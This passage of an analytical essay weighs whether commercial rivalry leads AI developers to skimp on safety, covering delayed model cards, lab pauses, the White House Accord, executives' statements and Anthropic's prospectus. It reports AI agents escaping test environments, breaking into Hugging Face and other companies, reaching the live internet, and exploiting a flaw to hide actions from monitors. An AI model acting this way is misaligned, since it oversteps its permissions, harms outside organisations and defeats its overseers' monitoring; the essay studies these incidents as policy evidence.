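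Anthropic kept some checks on using competitors as a reason to go ahead. If it justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve. It must also publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with competitors'. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The contents list of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

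### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, on a model's dangers and the tests it went through. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, which critics said lacked detail. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and didn't publish a model card until August. It had also missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework.

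A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and its staff may have finished the tests on time but been slow to write them up. xAI was a young company catching up with larger ones, which fits the models in which weaker teams take more risks, but its owner may also put little value on paperwork.

No US law required these reports at the time. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish one when they release a new frontier model, and OpenAI has written a separate governance framework to show how its practices meet that law and the EU's code of practice. This kind of rule removes most of the advantage of skipping the report, because every large competitor has to write one. It does less to keep companies from rushing the tests.

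### Pauses and withheld models

If competition always won, no developer in a close race would stop training or keep a finished model off the market. In the second half of 2026 two of them did:

| When | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | An unreleased model escaped its test environment |
| 1 September | OpenAI required stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra | Its tests showed that the model could attack well-protected computer systems |
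| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
| Autumn | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model needed more time to meet safety standards |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model | No incident, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei |

The August pause came after OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Because OpenAI stopped only after the break-in, the pause is little evidence of foresight. Fear of lawsuits could also explain it. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.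 Any of them might have a legal claim.

The safeguards for Astra are better evidence of foresight. OpenAI had decided in advance which abilities would count as critical, and it judged in *Path to Astra* that the model had them. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, so the company applied its strictest rule the first time doing so had a downside. But it did so only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when ignoring the result would have been very hard to defend.

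The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI relied on, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before resuming training and now trains frontier models without live internet access.

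An important question in the race models is whether developers learn anything by waiting. Here a delay of less than two weeks exposed real weaknesses, though outsiders found others. On 22 October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the two groups hadn't verified this.

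OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It also now requires safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to customers. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

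Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have served OpenAI's profits as well as safety. Businesses don't want an agent that oversteps its permissions, so a model that fails safety tests may also be a poor product. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have ruined the sale. It kept competing and went on to launch GPT-6.2. Still, it held back a flagship model while Anthropic was ahead of it in revenue, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a strong version of the rivalry claim were true.

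### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic moved the start of early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No public incident at the company forced the delay. Anthropic planned to use the time to move staff, improve alignment and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

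The announcement came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and 11 days after its shares began trading, when the pressure to please new investors should have been strong. A developer can evidently pause without having promised to, but if it chooses not to, outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

Amodei described the decision as proactive, but there are other possible explanations. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that the company hadn't confirmed them and that some experts considered them overblown. If they were even partly true, Anthropic had a much more urgent reason to improve its security. The new computing systems might also have needed the extra weeks anyway. And the company was under attack from people it had counted as allies, with more than 100 protesters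 outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, a gain of roughly $90 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. The delay probably cost far less. If the next model would have added 10% to annualised revenue of $81 billion, six weeks without it would cost about $930 million in sales. Investors don't seem to have minded, which counts against the idea that share prices fall after every delay. But the price of a newly listed company is volatile, and Anthropic's market value had touched $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Some buyers may also have heard the rumours and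 concluded that Anthropic had made a breakthrough.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system was meant to be at least as good as all the outsiders who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. This safety work proceeded quickly in a close race, although Anthropic set the target and judged the result itself.

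### Scoring the companies

Individual episodes are easy to select to fit an argument, so researchers have tried to score many companies in the same way. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the safety promises that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration into a checklist, then looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. On average, the companies earned just over half of the points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting models from theft, for which most received no points.

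The scores measure what companies disclose, and a company with a large communications department can disclose a great deal. A score of zero on security doesn't mean that a company leaves its models unprotected. A careful company might keep quiet about its security measures because describing them in public can help thieves.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies on public information and their survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other developers, including xAI and Meta, got grades in the D range. None of the eight got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that nobody can control.

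These grades depend on what the experts consider adequate, and the institute chose both the questions and the experts. Companies that answer the survey can also use it to present themselves well. The low marks on catastrophic risk are still worth taking seriously, because the same experts gave the same companies better marks in other areas.

The index can't show whether rivalry leads companies to neglect risk, since all the companies in it face competition. The leaders did better than the companies behind them, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict if each team knows only its own strength. But the leaders have also been doing this work longer, and two of the three recruited from the start many people who were worried about AI. A better test would be whether each company's scores fall over several years when its lead shrinks, but this is hard to check because the index's questions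 have changed between editions.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explained. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

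- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

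The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. All of this is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that the Accord has no penalties, supervising agency or named auditors. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

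The government has since added dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. Each company also picks and pays its own auditor.

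None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. The Accord could still make the race less dangerous if the audits are good. It applies the same duties to several close competitors, so a company that hires a strict auditor has a little less reason to fear that its rivals have no auditor.

In November, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would go further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. One limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework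 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic will accept on its own between a sixth and a quarter of the delay it wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference is a rough measure of how competition affects a company that says it wants to slow down. Part of the gap may have other causes. A company might sensibly start with a short trial, people who ask for legislation often ask for more than they expect to get, and a leading developer could gain from a law that makes its rivals wait. But the race models predict a gap in this direction, and Anthropic can test whether competition explains it by lengthening its own waiting period if its competitors agree to the same one.

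## What AI executives, staff and company documents say

Several heads of AI companies say publicly that their rivals make them move faster than they would like. If they are telling the truth, their statements are direct evidence for the claim about competition, from people in a good position to know. But an executive who wanted to move fast and avoid blame would say the same thing. Such statements deserve more weight if they went against the speaker's interests, or if the speaker wrote them privately and didn't expect to use them in an argument.

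### "You could just slow down"

At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected AI to match people at almost everything in five to ten years. Dario Amodei expected this in perhaps one or two. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

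When the moderator told Amodei he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the only competition left would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work that out.

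In another panel, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Transformer concluded that the executives were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but his answer is also consistent with a stag hunt, since in both games each player would rather have everyone stop than have everyone race. Asking whether Google would secretly start again once its rivals had stopped would be more useful, because the two games differ on that point. Hassabis also risked very little by giving this answer, since nobody expected every country to agree.

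Amodei had expressed confidence that he could work things out with Hassabis. By September, he wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support, and in November he asked for laws. Either the legal obstacles or the rivalry between American companies was greater than he had implied.

Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks without any agreement with China, which shows that it could slow down a little by itself. The delay is a small part of the difference between Amodei's timeline and Hassabis's, so Amodei may still be right that one company can't make it up alone.

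### Amodei's essay and the replies

In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and worsen AI's risks. He had become convinced that the industry must slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

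He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The results of the race models depend heavily on whether waiting helps, and Amodei said it does, even though his company earns money by not waiting. But he also expected a coordinated slowdown to work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he wasn't offering to give up Anthropic's lead.

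Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Altman's promise was the most substantial of these replies because outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

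Governments were less supportive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An executive who expected these reactions could endorse a worldwide slowdown without much fear of having to carry it out.

### Who gains from a slower pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. A speed limit that applies equally to everyone can help the leader stay ahead. Karpf also asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

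The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects more broadly that rules which large developers can afford would crush new ones. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties raise the worry that evaluators may be too lenient, like the New York garages that passed too many cars.

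The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his theory to Amodei's essay. Amodei has partly answered this objection. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks for fewer hurdles for small companies that aren't working at the frontier. But that wouldn't help a company about to reach the frontier and threaten Anthropic.

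Altman and Musk had less reason than Amodei to preserve the current ranking, because their companies would benefit from overtaking Anthropic. Their support therefore counts against the idea that the proposal protects only Anthropic, though it could still protect all three companies from newcomers.

Even if Anthropic would benefit from a rule, that doesn't show that Amodei is insincere or that the rule would be bad for other people. In Gan's model, purely selfish firms would welcome a common rule because it makes each of them less likely to lose everything in a catastrophe. Whether Anthropic benefits matters less than the details of the rule, especially whether newcomers can meet it and who picks the evaluators.

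The objection that executives use competition as an excuse is harder to dismiss. In Gan's model, a big cut by one of three firms has about a quarter of the effect of the same cut by all three. An executive can therefore fairly say "we can't solve this alone", but not that there is no point in slowing down alone. Executives who infer the second claim from the first can keep racing and still feel responsible.

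A company could also support a limit that it expects to break. The New Indian Express compares a limit on AI improving itself with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies would help detect violations, so a company's willingness to let them in is a better sign of sincerity than its support for the limit.

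### What staff say and what they give up

According to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his stock options vested. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He appears to have given up a lot of money by leaving, so his warning is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the value of his shares.

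Two of Coxon's former colleagues made similar statements but stayed. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, another article republished from the Wall Street Journal, reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, said he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of survival. That trade is hypothetical, so his statement is weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation. But both men publicly contradicted the reassuring picture a company would normally want to present before selling shares.

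These statements are good evidence that some insiders take the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence of why the companies act as they do, because a researcher who trains models doesn't necessarily know why executives chose a release date.

The same article describes a more direct effect of rivalry. OpenAI set one of its models to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, and OpenAI's researchers celebrated the result as a victory in the race. The rumours changed what OpenAI worked on, but that doesn't mean the company cut any safety work to do so.

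Employees can also push companies towards safety. Amodei wrote in his November essay that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claimed that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and he calls this a race to the top.

This effect is plausible because good researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But it works only for practices that recruits can see, and the evidence for it so far is mostly Amodei's own account. The idea is also convenient for Anthropic. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over the others, which gives Anthropic a safety reason to seek the lead it would seek for profit anyway. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

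The staff who speak in public aren't a representative sample. People who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to resign or write about it, and people who think it is overwhelming may never have taken the job. Others may agree with Coxon but stay quiet because they need the income, hope to change the company from inside or fear breaking a confidentiality agreement. The sample also leaves out staff in China and the contractors who do much of the testing.

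The number of signatures on an open letter doesn't show how many people read it and disagreed. An anonymous survey would be more informative if it reached everyone at a company and asked about specific decisions, such as whether tests they considered necessary had ever been cut short to meet a launch date.

### Money in OpenAI's records

A private diary is useful evidence because its author isn't trying to impress investors or regulators. In January 2026 Musk, who is suing OpenAI, shared an excerpt from the diary of its co-founder Greg Brockman. Brockman had written about getting free of Musk's control and then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

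Musk presented the excerpt as proof of a plot to steal a charity. According to Transformer, Brockman replied that Musk had cherry-picked it, and that the passage was about whether to accept Musk's "draconian terms" for a for-profit company they had both agreed to create. Musk owns a competing AI company, so he had his own reasons for choosing those lines.

The excerpt shows that one founder thought about becoming very rich while deciding on OpenAI's future. It contains nothing about safety, and many people who want to be rich still do their jobs carefully, so it can't show that the money made him take a danger less seriously.

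Competition is another possible explanation for OpenAI's interest in money. In 2018 emails that OpenAI later published, Musk warned that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year to stay relevant next to Google's DeepMind. A charity would have struggled to raise that much. If the founders believed him, they needed a company that could attract investors, whether or not any of them wanted to get rich.

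In 2019 OpenAI created a company with a limit on profits. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity that controlled the company. In May 2025 Altman told staff that the limit made sense when a single dominant developer seemed likely, but not in a world with many strong ones. OpenAI removed the limit that October, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

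Altman gave competition as the reason for dropping a promise that had reduced the financial reward for winning. His explanation fits the rivalry claim well, because a company that limits its investors' profits will find it harder to raise money if its rivals don't limit theirs.

Removing the limit probably encouraged risk-taking less than it might seem. In the earlier worked example, a prize worth 100 times the business already led a firm to accept almost as much risk as an unlimited prize would. If OpenAI's position was similar, a limit of 100 times had hardly restrained it. However, the change replaced the charity's claim to the most extreme profits with an ordinary shareholding.

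### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is in some ways more reliable than a speech, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in it. But the threat of a lawsuit also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of. OpenAI submitted its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so Anthropic's is the one available for study.

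Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That is 28% of the document, compared with about 15% for SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for it to adopt adequate safety measures. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, objected that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race" while admitting that safety could fall behind.

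Two of these warnings support assumptions in the economic models. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could harm its own business through public anger and new regulation. Race models assume this kind of shared harm. Anthropic also said that a catastrophe could cause damages too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Insurance therefore can't solve Shavell's judgment-proof problem for a disaster on that scale.

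In September, Amodei wrote that developers must pursue AI that improves itself "very carefully, if at all". After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that self-improvement was nevertheless the company's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it.

The two positions are compatible if Anthropic thinks that everyone should go slowly but that it would lose too much by going slowly alone. That is almost exactly the rivalry claim, in a document where false statements can bring heavy penalties. But investors also want to hear that a company has a plan to win, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the plan whatever its managers privately thought of the danger.

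Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had played down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic apparently expected investors to prefer a company that would sacrifice less for safety. That expectation may have been wrong, since its shares rose when it announced the delay a month later. Mowshowitz had also read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, so the company turned out to be more cautious than he had expected from reading it.

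### What the law and the trust can compel

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so someone harmed by a model can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Courts also accept almost any balance between these interests that informed directors without a conflict of interest might reasonably choose.

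The duty therefore does more to protect a cautious board than to restrain a reckless one. Shareholders will struggle to win a lawsuit against directors who delay a profitable model for safety reasons. But if the directors release the model too early, they can say that its benefits to medicine outweighed the danger, and a court probably won't second-guess them.

The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has more power because, as the company stated in its prospectus, it can generally also remove those directors. A board majority that disagreed with a release could block it or dismiss the chief executive.

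But the seven founders share a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one chosen for its knowledge of AI safety.

If the group that holds this stock has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special votes end, International Business Times reported. Until then, restraint at Anthropic depends largely on the founders, who own shares that would gain value if the company beat its competitors. But the arrangement also protects them from outside investors who might want to remove them for being too careful.

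### Profit compared with the other motives

Executives explain their speed by pointing to rival companies, China and the good that AI could do. They talk less about wanting money themselves, although Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", as Quartz noted in a report on one of his essays. Each reason has some support and some evidence that fits it badly:

| Reason for going fast | Evidence for it | Evidence that fits badly |
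|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Anthropic told investors it would lose without self-improving AI, on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back a model alone |
| China | Amodei gave this reason at Davos | Amodei also describes a US lead that a coordinated slowdown would preserve |
| Benefits to humanity | Amodei and Hassabis have long worked towards cures for disease | Hassabis says the industry does too little of this kind of work |
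| Profit | Brockman's diary and OpenAI's removal of the profit limit | Anthropic refused military uses that cost it a large customer |

The argument that competition with China rules out a slowdown is weaker than it sounded at Davos. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. If he is right, another month of work could easily change which American company wins but would do little to change which country does. Rivalry between companies would then explain more of their hurry than rivalry between countries.

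Belief in AI's benefits can make people hurry even when they have no competitors. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and someone with that experience might think that any delay means more deaths. In November he said a pause was both infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits. He would apparently keep building AI even if every competitor stopped, though more slowly.

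Distrust of other developers is another motive to compete that has nothing to do with money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he left OpenAI because he thought its leaders weren't taking the risks seriously. Someone who believes this has a good reason to compete, since losing would leave the technology to developers they consider careless.

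AI company staff can easily be wrong when they believe their own company's approach is safer. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic researchers at first took the attack on Hugging Face as proof that their approach was safer. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also attacked outside companies.

None of this shows that larger expected profits made any particular executive take the danger less seriously. Finding out would require records like those Boeing had to hand over, such as messages from the week when managers decided to shorten a test. Mentions of a rival's launch would support the claim about competition, while messages that mentioned only the revenue from releasing sooner would support the claim about profits.
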